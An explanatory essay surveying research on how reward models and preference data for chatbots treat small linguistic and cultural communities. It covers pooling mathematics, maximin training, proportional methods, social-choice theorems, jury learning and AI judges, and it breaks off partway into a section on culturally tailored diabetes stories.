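A few people can supply most of the comparisons that train a reward model. Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants produced 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) notes that 28 of those people supplied most of the comparisons. If a project drew its annotators at random, a community that makes up 1% of the population would have no members on about a third of 115-person panels and about three quarters of 28-person panels.

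### The answers on offer

People can show a preference only if the answers they choose between differ in a way they care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model generates only secular replies, religious users have to pick one of those, and the data won't record that they wanted something else.

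To see how well models cover what people want, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. The answers varied along two scales based on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries, so a user's nationality would poorly predict which answer they wanted.

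The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Asking a model for four independent answers didn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets included an answer that leaned traditional, as would be expected if about one answer in 25 did. Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, which makes each kind of answer less likely once the set contains one like it. They implemented this by asking one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

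They also tested whether this helps a model learn by training two Llama models towards each end of the two scales, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers and later scoring the results. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The AI judge matched human labels on only 86% of comparisons on one scale and 78% on the other, so the exact win rates are uncertain. But the same judge scored every version, and its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

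Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset first released in July 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divided on each one.

None of these is a small language, and the method may not carry over to one. It works if the model can write the missing answer when asked. That seems to be true for religious condolences, but fewer than one in five of Qwen3's answers in Cornish English passed. If all four candidates were in bad Cornish English, a speaker would have no good answer to choose, however much they differed, so the project would have to pay speakers to write some of them.

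### The vote on each item

When several people judge the same prompt, a project often keeps only the winning answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what this discards in Malaysia. One example is the country's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both dates are defensible, but a dataset with one winner per question will drop one of them.

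Their study had 20 participants and 107 prompts. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer. On 23 prompts, all three people accepted more than one.

The sample is small, and Chua and colleagues don't offer 79% as an estimate for Malaysia as a whole. Participants accepted 65% of the answers overall. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, more than one answer would have won a majority on about 80% of the prompts. So the 79% may show only that people accept answers readily, and it isn't evidence that the discarded answers reflect a shared local outlook.

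The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. In one, the discarded answer explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation, though a reader might have taken the proverb as an insult.

If the study had forced participants to choose one answer each, nobody would have known that they found a second one acceptable. A minority's favourite answer may be one that the majority would also have been happy with, in which case the project loses it for no good reason.

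*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate-speech labels from three annotators per post. It suggests that training on the majority label also makes models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and its extension to reward models is only a hypothesis.

### Fitting one reward model

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and makes the probability that someone chooses A over B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

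P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. The same formula turned around gives the gap that fits an observed choice rate, p:

rA − rB = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from people who choose A over B with probability 0.9, and 10% come from a minority who choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the learned gap between A's score and B's is ln(0.82/0.18), or +1.52. A model fitted to the minority's comparisons alone would learn a gap of −2.20. The pooled model scores A above B even for the minority, who choose B 90% of the time.

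| Minority's share of comparisons | Pooled rate for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | +2.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | +2.19 |
| 1% | 0.892 | +2.11 |
| 10% | 0.820 | +1.52 |
| 40% | 0.580 | +0.32 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 |

At 0.1% of comparisons, the minority leaves almost no trace. Ordinary noise in the data would easily hide a change from 2.20 to 2.19.

Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. If three random people from this mixed pool judge each pair and the project keeps the answer at least two of them chose, A wins 91% of the time and the learned gap grows to +2.37. That is larger than the gap for the majority group alone, so the vote removes most of the minority's influence and also exaggerates the majority's preference.

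More can disappear when the developer trains the chatbot on these scores. In the standard formula, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(its earlier probability) × exp(r/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. Suppose it was equally likely to give A or B before training, and the learned gap is +1.52. With β = 1, it will give B 18% of the time, matching the pool. With β = 0.5 it gives B less than 5% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about once in four million answers.

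These losses can add up across traits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style will get a model that suits them on none of them. Even people in the majority on one trait may be in the minority on another. If 60% of users share the majority's taste on each of three unrelated traits, only 22% share it on all three.

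### When the prompt identifies the community

The example above assumes that both groups respond to the same prompt. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score answers differently when someone writes in a dialect. German speakers' preferences about German need not outweigh the comparisons that Sutsilvan speakers make on Sutsilvan prompts. In principle, pooled training can preserve a minority's judgements about its own language if its members made enough of those comparisons.

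Questions of culture and values are harder because the prompt may not show that the user belongs to a minority. A deaf person or a member of a diaspora may write to a chatbot in ordinary English, and without other clues the model will give them the answer that suits the larger population.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in mainstream American English and in African American Language, the paper's term for AAVE. When the prompt was in dialect, the models still tended to favour replies in mainstream English. All 17 were also worse at picking the better answer in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when someone asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when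 the same request was in dialect.

Some of this may be a reaction to unnatural text, because a rule-based program produced the dialect versions. Mire and colleagues also scored pairs of texts written by people, though without any prompt, and 11 of the 17 models gave the dialect version the higher average score. The study also doesn't show that pooling caused the drop in accuracy, since the models may have seen little of the dialect in training.

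### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

The "impossibility result" in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early formal proof that a chatbot trained on one pooled reward model can't serve a distinctive group as well as a chatbot trained for that group alone.

The proof begins with the distance between the group and the pool. In the earlier example, the minority chooses A 10% of the time and the pool chooses it 82% of the time, a distance of 0.72. This equals the distance between the two groups (0.8) multiplied by the share of comparisons that came from the other group (0.9). The majority is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 from the pool.

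More generally, if group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons, the group's distance from the pool is at least ε(1 − η(u)). Here ε is the distance from u to another group, j, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them.

This distance carries over to the reward models. If φ* stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model and φu* for those of a model that fits group u, then

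‖φ* − φu*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

where D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer.

The theorem then concerns the alignment gap. This is how much better the group's own reward model scores the best chatbot for that group than the chatbot trained on pooled rewards:

alignment gap ≥ λ ε²(1 − η(u))² / (64 β² L D²)

β is the same setting as before. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is zero if some features merely repeat others. L is a constant that grows if the chatbot gives some answers very rarely. (The published theorem omits the two squares in the numerator, but its proof requires them. The corrected bound is weaker.)

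The proof assumes that:

- rewards are a linear function of the features, which have a limited size
- there is unlimited data
- every answer keeps at least some minimum probability
- one group is uniquely the most different from the rest.

Pooled training also assumes that a single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the pooled choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this isn't generally possible. Suppose 90% of people score A above B by 2.20 and B above C by another 2.20, while the other 10% have the reverse gaps. The pool then prefers A to B 82% of the time, and B to C at the same rate. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits those two rates predicts that the pool will choose A over C 95% of the time, but the actual rate is only 89%.

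The theorem establishes only that there is some loss, which is a weaker result than the word "impossibility" suggests. If λ is close to zero or L is very large, the guaranteed loss is tiny, though the actual loss may be larger.

The experiments give a better idea of the size. In one, 80% of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned from the pooled data to write positive reviews but not short ones. In another, GPT-4 played users who wanted answers that a schoolchild could follow and users who wanted answers that only a PhD student could. A single reward model then tried to predict the choices of both groups:

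| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the reward model was slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting what the minority wanted. But the users were simulated and given opposite tastes by design, so their conflict was about as sharp as it could be. Some newer work has similar set-ups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for instance, uses three groups of 20 raters programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Such simulations can show what pooling does to groups that disagree, but not how often real communities are so clearly divided.

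### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Pooling may not serve people well even on average, which weakens one defence of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a single reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. What suits this imagined user can be a poor choice for the real population.

A comparison records strength of feeling very imperfectly, because however much someone dislikes one option, they can do no more than choose the other. Suppose 90% of people mildly prefer A to B and choose it 60% of the time, a reward gap of +0.41. The other 10% strongly dislike A and choose it 1% of the time, a gap of −4.60. If we treat the two groups' rewards as comparable, the average gap is −0.09, slightly in favour of B. But the pooled choice rate is 54% for A, so the reward model learns a gap of +0.16 and scores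 A higher.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a particular model of how people choose, recording how long they take can supply the missing information. That would help a minority with strong feelings, but an average can still go against the minority.

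Pooled preference training often amounts to a Borda count (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*), a rule with a long history in elections that differs from taking the average. An answer's Borda score is how often it beats the alternatives people saw, so the result depends on which alternatives the project offered.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers. The groups' average rewards are 4.5 for the first answer, 5 for the second and 4 for the third, so the second is best. Training picks the second answer if the third makes up 2% of the candidate answers, but picks the first if the third makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data wouldn't help.

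Gölz and colleagues also calculated the average result in the worst case. Suppose people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison. For some populations, even the best possible method will deliver no more than about 39% of the average benefit a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's preferences. Training on a single reward model can do roughly twice as badly as the best method when choices are very consistent, and even worse when training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. These limits are for worst-case populations, so a typical loss could be much smaller.

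Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a good result for the whole population doesn't guarantee a good result for each group within it. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A method that ignored group membership gave the worst-served group roughly 78% of the benefit it would have had from the best single choice for that group. A method that used each person's group memberships raised this to about 93%.

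But their mathematical guarantee needs a lot of data from each group. With four possible answers, two groups and 95% confidence, it doesn't rule out even the worst possible result until about 2,000 members of a group have each made a comparison. That is twice the number of Sutsilvan speakers. The method may work well with far fewer, but a very small community would have to rely on it without the guarantee.

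### The average score

If a minority has vanished in training, testing ought to reveal it. A single average can fail to do so even when it is perfect. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups. One group prefers answer A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a model predicts the reverse:

| | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
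| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The overall match is exact, yet the model is badly wrong about everyone.

When the minority is small, a model's average score can stay high even if errors don't cancel out like this. If a model satisfies 95% of the majority and nobody in a community that makes up 0.1% of the test, its average is still 94.9%.

A test can hide the minority's loss if it weights groups by their share of the training data. MaxMin-RLHF weighted both groups equally in testing, and total accuracy fell from 68.6% with balanced training data to 56.8% when majority data outnumbered minority data ten to one. Weighting them by share would have raised the second figure to 68.9%, slightly above the balanced result, even though accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points.

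## Which ways of combining judgements protect a small group?

A project that keeps a small group's judgements separate from everyone else's must still decide how much they should count. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer needs a rule for choosing it, and the usual rule, an average over all users, tends to favour larger groups. Other rules protect small groups better, but most of them need information that a project with three judges may not have.

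### One choice under different rules

Suppose a chatbot could answer a question in three ways. A large group makes up 95% of its users and a small group makes up 5%. Each answer has a value for each group, from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal:

| Answer | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Across all users, A has an average value of 0.95, B of 0.79 and C of 0.34. The average therefore picks A, which is useless to the small group. Other rules give different results:

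| Rule | Answer given | Value to the large group | Value to the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users | A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average over groups, equally weighted | B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Maximin, same answer every time | B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Maximin, answers may vary | B 78% of the time, C 22% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Proportional lottery | A 95% of the time, C 5% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Steering | A to the large group, C to the small one | 1.00 | 1.00 |

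Maximin scores each answer by its value to the group it serves worst. The scores are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, so B wins. A proportional lottery picks each group's favourite answer with a probability equal to the group's share of users. Steering gives each user the answer that suits their group.

B looks like a sensible compromise, since the large group gives up 0.2 and the small group gains 0.6. The lottery never picks B, because it is nobody's favourite. Maximin can also favour the small group more than many people would like. If the chatbot may vary its answers, maximin mixes in some C, which takes 0.11 from 95% of users to give another 0.09 to the remaining 5%.

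The averages and maximin also assume that 0.6 means the same thing for both groups. The lottery and steering need only each group's favourite, which is much easier to find out.

### Equal weight and the list of groups

Giving every group equal weight makes the result depend on what counts as a group. Suppose the small group speaks two dialects and someone lists the speakers of each as a separate group. Each of the three groups now has a third of the weight, and C beats B by 0.77 to 0.67, though nobody has changed their mind. Dividing the large group into four has the opposite effect, and A wins again. Wu and Bodhwani mention the same weakness in systems that combine several models, each representing one perspective.

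This could easily happen in Switzerland. If each of the four national languages has one vote, Romansh has a quarter of the votes. If each of the five regional idioms of Romansh has its own vote, Romansh has five votes out of eight, and German speakers could fairly respond by claiming a vote for each of their own dialects.

One remedy is to let speakers of the five idioms keep separate panels for questions of correctness but share a single vote on anything that affects all of Switzerland.

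Weighting by population avoids the problem because a group's parts have the same total weight as the whole group. Maximin also gives the same result when a group splits into two halves with the same preferences. But if their preferences differ, the result depends on whichever half is worse off, so each new division can change which group determines the result.

### Maximin training

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that a chatbot trained on one pooled reward model can't fully serve a distinctive group, proposed maximin training as a remedy. It works as follows:

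1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts a separate reward model for each.
2. A program assigns every judge to the group whose reward model best predicts that judge's choices.
3. The program refits each reward model to the judges now in its group. It repeats the sorting and refitting until the assignments settle.
4. It scores the chatbot's answers with every reward model and finds the group with the lowest average score.
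5. It trains the chatbot for one step to raise that group's score, without moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Then it scores all the groups again, because a different one may now be worst off.

The developer doesn't have to know anyone's dialect or religion, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person.

The main test again used GPT-4 to play the users, 30 in each of two groups. The sorting put every user in the right group by the fourth round. For one pair of groups, judged on 50 prompts, the maximin chatbot's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A chatbot trained on one pooled reward model, with ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, beat the original model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time.

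Much of that 15-point gain for the second group comes from balanced data, because the maximin chatbot learned from equal numbers of both groups. A pooled chatbot that also learned from equal numbers scored 56.0% and 52.0%, so maximin itself added about 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other. Neither test included a very small group, since even the minority in the GPT-2 test supplied a fifth of the data.

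The sorting may miss a group that has only a few judges. If a developer asks for two groups in data from a thousand people, the clearest division might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Three speakers of a small dialect would be placed in one of these groups, and the training would do nothing for their dialect. If the developer has recorded who speaks the dialect, they can skip the sorting and fit a reward model to the three speakers alone, but the speakers' mistakes and personal tastes would then count as the group's view.

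Noise does the most damage when there are many groups. Suppose ten communities have three judges each, and 80% of every community approves of the chatbot's answers. Two times in three, at least one panel will have a majority against the answers by chance. Training would then concentrate on a community that is served just as well as the others.

With only two groups, maximin can be steadier than equal weighting. Suppose the small group's ratings of B have a standard deviation of 0.3 and everything else in the example is certain. Equal weighting switches from B to C if the three judges' average rating of B falls below 0.5, which happens about 28% of the time. Maximin switches only if that average falls below 0.3, which happens about 4% of the time.

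Deciding which group is worst off is harder. Bradley-Terry reward models learn only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of the model's predictions, but it makes the group look well served, so training passes it over. Someone has to choose a common zero, such as the score of the original chatbot's answers, and a common scale, and these choices partly determine which group maximin protects.

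### Proportional shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from four axioms, or conditions that a fair method should meet. The first two are old ones from the theory of voting, and the others are new:

- Monotonicity: if someone moves an answer up their ranking, the chatbot mustn't give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one answer above another, the chatbot must give it at least as often.
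- Population-proportional alignment: if a share w of people rank an answer first, the chatbot must give it with a probability of at least α × w. Exact proportionality means α = 1.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misstates its preferences can't raise its favourite above a limit tied to the group's size.

If nothing holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour, standard training makes it always give the answer with the highest pooled score. This rule satisfies the two old axioms and violates both new ones. The proportional lottery satisfies all four, but a developer can't run it on comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparison results.

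Comparisons do set an upper limit. If only 5% of people choose C over A, then C can't be the favourite of more than 5%. The method of Kim and colleagues takes each answer's worst result against any other answer, u, and gives answer i with probability

uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. In the example, A gets 95% of the choices against either rival. B gets only 5% against A, and C gets 5% against either. The chatbot therefore gives A 90.5% of the time, and B and C 4.8% each. B gets a share because the comparisons can't rule out that the people who chose it over A like it best. The small group could raise C to 5% by pretending to prefer A to B, but no higher.

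This method needs no information about groups, or even about who made which comparison, but its guarantees are limited. It counts only first choices, so a compromise like B gets no credit for being widely acceptable. No method that relies on comparisons can guarantee every population an α above 2/M, which is one tenth when there are 20 answers. This method also can't guarantee that an answer wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

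Proportionality lowers overall popularity. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method reached an α of 0.49, compared with 0 for standard training. But people preferred its picks to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. In a chatbot test with simulated users, the gain over DPO was clear when users differed about style (0.50 against 0.38) and slight when they differed about expertise (0.14 against 0.13).

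A proportional lottery gives a tiny group only a tiny share. If a chatbot ran one whenever someone asked for "Romansh", it would reply in Sutsilvan about 3% of the time, even to a Sutsilvan speaker. That would be absurd in a private conversation. The method makes more sense for something everyone shares, such as a news site that publishes one AI-written article a day and rotates the idioms, with Sutsilvan getting about 11 days a year.

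Judges' mistakes can completely hide a very small group. Suppose a community makes up 0.1% of the judges and prefers C, while everyone else prefers A, and all judges mistakenly pick the option they don't prefer 2% of the time. C then gets 2.1% of the choices against A, compared with 2.0% if the community didn't exist.

### What Arrow's and Sen's theorems rule out

All of these rules have drawbacks, and two theorems explain partly why. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies both theorems to training on human feedback.

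Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted the collective ranking to be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C. He also wanted it to follow any unanimous preference, and to order A and B based only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rule that always meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

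Pooled training often amounts to a Borda count, which is not a dictatorship and so must break one of the theorem's conditions. It breaks the last one, which is why showing people a third answer more often could change the winner in Shirali and colleagues' example. But the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. Averages and maximin also use strength of preference, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, provided that someone can compare strength across groups.

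Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem is closer to a small community's situation. It shows that no rule can always both follow unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide their own private matter.

Imagine two villages choosing how a chatbot should talk to them. The upper village dislikes slang, but would rather put up with it than let the lower village's impressionable young people have it. The lower village likes slang, but would most enjoy seeing the upper village get it. If each village decides for itself, only the lower village gets slang, yet both would prefer that only the upper village got it.

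Mishra concludes that developers can't align a model with everyone democratically. The paper recommends that they publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users. These recommendations are sensible, but Sen's theorem doesn't rule out respecting several groups at once. The villages conflict only because each has wishes about the other's replies. A project can ignore those wishes and let each village decide its own replies.

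### Choosing the jury

So far the make-up of the data has been a given. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made it an explicit choice by letting a developer decide who sits on the panel. Their system detected toxic comments online:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual judge would rate any comment. It uses the judge's past ratings and group memberships, and the text of the comment.
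2. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, normally twelve. The allocation can depend on the topic, with extra seats for women, say, when a comment is about women.
3. For a new comment, the program draws judges at random to fill the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and returns the median result.

The dataset had 107,620 comments, most with five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black judges, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard model to 0.65.

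Sixteen moderators of online communities then composed their own juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data, and they changed about 14% of the verdicts, mostly on comments the original judges had disagreed about.

In the three-answer example, suppose that each juror rates each answer by its value to the juror's own group, and the jury picks the answer with the highest average rating. If the small group holds up to two of the twelve seats, A wins. With three seats, A and B tie. With four to six, B wins, and with seven or more, C wins. A jury drawn at random from all users would have no member of the small group 54% of the time.

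The method doesn't determine how many seats a group should get, but it lets people see that decision and argue about it. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could leave out a group that matters or seat people with racist views, and they suggest publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try different ones. They also worry that a seat for "a Black woman" could suggest that all Black women would vote alike, so their interface shows where each juror stands within the group.

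The developer must know every judge's group memberships, some of which, like sexual orientation, are private. The method also needs a fair number of judges from each group. The program does not allow a group more seats than it has judges, so three speakers of a small dialect could hold at most three of the twelve seats. A jury of six would give them half the seats, but the same three people would sit on all 100 juries. The verdict would look very stable, but that stability would not show whether other speakers agree.

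### Three judges for each Arabic dialect

Three judges can still supply enough labels to model each of them if they label thousands of items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested this on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist towards women. None of these dialects is spoken by a small community, but each panel was the same size as the Cornish one.

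Judges had to be nationals of the country who were born there and still lived there. In a first pilot, the researchers had selected people by residence alone, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. One of these participants had a different nationality, and another was a national who had been born abroad and lived outside the region, apparently despite the residence check.

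The stricter rule suits a study of how people within each country judge sexism, but it excludes the whole diaspora and anyone who moved to the country as a baby. Because the researchers adopted it after seeing whose labels stood out, it may have removed some real variation as well as some bad judges.

All three judges agreed on 66% of the comments, and AC1 was 0.56. Any two judges gave the same label about 77% of the time. Judges repeated their earlier verdict 93% of the time when the researchers showed them a comment they had already labelled, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The Moroccan judges differed most, with one calling 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%.

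Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways. Suppose two of the three judges called a comment sexist:

| Training | What the model learns to predict | What it keeps of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | "Sexist" | Nothing |
| Soft labels | Two thirds sexist | How many dissented |
| Per-judge | A separate verdict for each judge | Who dissented |

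All three versions matched the majority verdict about equally well, with average F1 scores of 0.75 or 0.76. They differed in how close they came to the real split of votes, and soft labels had opposite effects on comments that divided the judges and comments that didn't. The next table shows how the average gap between the predicted and the real share of "sexist" votes changed, compared with hard labels, when the models trained on all three dialects together:

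| Model and training | Contested comments | Unanimous comments |
|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, soft labels | 12.9 points closer | 5.2 points further off |
| AraBERT, soft labels | 10.7 points closer | 3.9 points further off |
| MARBERT, per-judge | 4.3 points closer | No clear change |
| AraBERT, per-judge | No clear change | No clear change |

Because only 31% of the test comments were contested, the gains and losses from soft labels nearly cancelled out. Models trained on a single dialect mostly showed the same pattern with soft labels, but MARBERT showed the reverse on Egyptian comments. Per-judge training on one dialect gave mixed results. For Saudi and Egyptian, it moved the models further from the judges on contested comments.

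The soft-label models seem to have become less confident about all comments, which helps where people disagree but hurts where they agree. The models learned little about which comments were contested. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.67 at telling contested comments from unanimous ones, while a simple program that counts words scored up to 0.60. For a small community, soft labels can therefore preserve a dissenting view, but they can also make a model less confident about things that everyone in the community agrees on.

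Each panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. On a question about sexism towards women, the men could outvote the woman every time. A soft label records that one of the three dissented, but not which one. Per-judge training keeps her verdict separate, so a project could give it more weight, as a jury would. But she is only one young woman, and other women in her country may judge differently.

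The hard-label models and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general model from OpenAI, were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and on 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. Part of this "error" is agreement with the outvoted judge, but not all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 35 comments giving religious advice on matters like women's dress that the majority had passed and both Arabic models had classified correctly. All three judges had passed 23 of them. GPT-5.6 Terra's instructions included the judges' definition of sexism, so it probably applied that definition differently.

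### Covering, steering and matching

A chatbot doesn't always have to settle on one answer. Wu and Bodhwani organise the research on pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement as part of the target, around three aims:

- Overton pluralism covers the range of views that people hold, usually in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
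- Steerable pluralism adapts the reply to a perspective, group or value that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it.

Presenting the range of views favours a small group most, because a view held by 5% of people can get as much space as one held by 95%. This suits contested questions about values, but it is little use for deciding how to spell a word, because a reply should use one spelling.

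A model can also look pluralistic by inventing views, so Wu and Bodhwani ask for two measurements. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the views it mentions that people hold. If people hold five views and a model lists four, three of which are real, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%.

A model can closely match how a population's answers are distributed and still leave out a small group. Suppose 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

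The survey covers 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026. Only 29 of them both pursued one of these aims and checked the result against real people's judgements. Some did so in more than one way, which gives 38 entries:

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering to a stated view | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Matching the population's shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

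The empty cell at the top right matters most for a small group. Nobody in this collection had checked whether a model covers the range of views inside a particular subgroup. A model might present "the Deaf view" on a question as one position among several, when deaf people hold four different views. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a test in which several groups give their views on the same question, and each group's judgement of which views are defensible is recorded. They want the groups to be well sampled, which is difficult for a small community.

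The 14 entries for subgroups aren't necessarily about small groups either, because a subgroup in the survey can be as large as all the women in a country.

### Steering without stereotypes

Steering gave both groups their ideal answer in the example, but only because each user's group was known. Suppose the chatbot has to infer the group from how people write, and it correctly identifies 80% of the small group but also mistakes 5% of the large group for members of it. Out of 1,000 users, it will pick out 40 people from the small group and about 48 from the large one. If it gives all of them C, more than half will get an answer meant for the other group.

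The compromise, B, has the highest expected value when the chance that a user belongs to the small group is between 25% and 56%. Below that range A has the highest, and above it C does. The users the chatbot picked out have a 46% chance, so it should give them B or ask them what they want.

Even when a chatbot is told which group a user belongs to, it can exaggerate what members think. Suppose 60% of a community approves of something. A model estimates 80% without information about the user, and 20% when told the user belongs to the community. The estimate moved in the right direction, but its error doubled from 20 points to 40. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring whether steering brings a model's answers closer to the group's real answers, not just whether they change. They also recommend rewording the instruction to see if the effect lasts, and including questions on which the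 group hardly differs from everyone else, where a good model's answers should barely change.

These checks need real answers from the group. With only three judges, the votes can easily misrepresent the community's view, so it would be hard to tell a stereotype from an accurate estimate.

It is safer to steer a chatbot by what a user requests than by her identity. Someone who asks for a reply in Sutsilvan, or for advice that takes her religion seriously, has said what she wants, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess it from her surname. This approach still needs judges who can tell whether the Sutsilvan is good.

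## Can an AI judge stand in for missing speakers?

If a project can't find enough people to check a chatbot's Sutsilvan, it can have another model do it for very little money. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models check 3,000 sentences in 30 languages for grammatical errors, at a cost of about two cents to 240 dollars per model. Three speakers of a small dialect might need weeks to check as many sentences.

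An AI judge may have learned mostly from text by people outside the community. English makes up 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a collection of web text that developers use for training. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each. AI judges of English dialects did worst on the questions that most need a speaker of the dialect. Studies of other communities have had mixed results.

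### Stories for five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write short illustrated stories about living with type 2 diabetes. The stories were for five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. The models wrote the Mozambican stories in Portuguese and the rest in English, so the study tested cultural fit, not knowledge of the communities' own languages.

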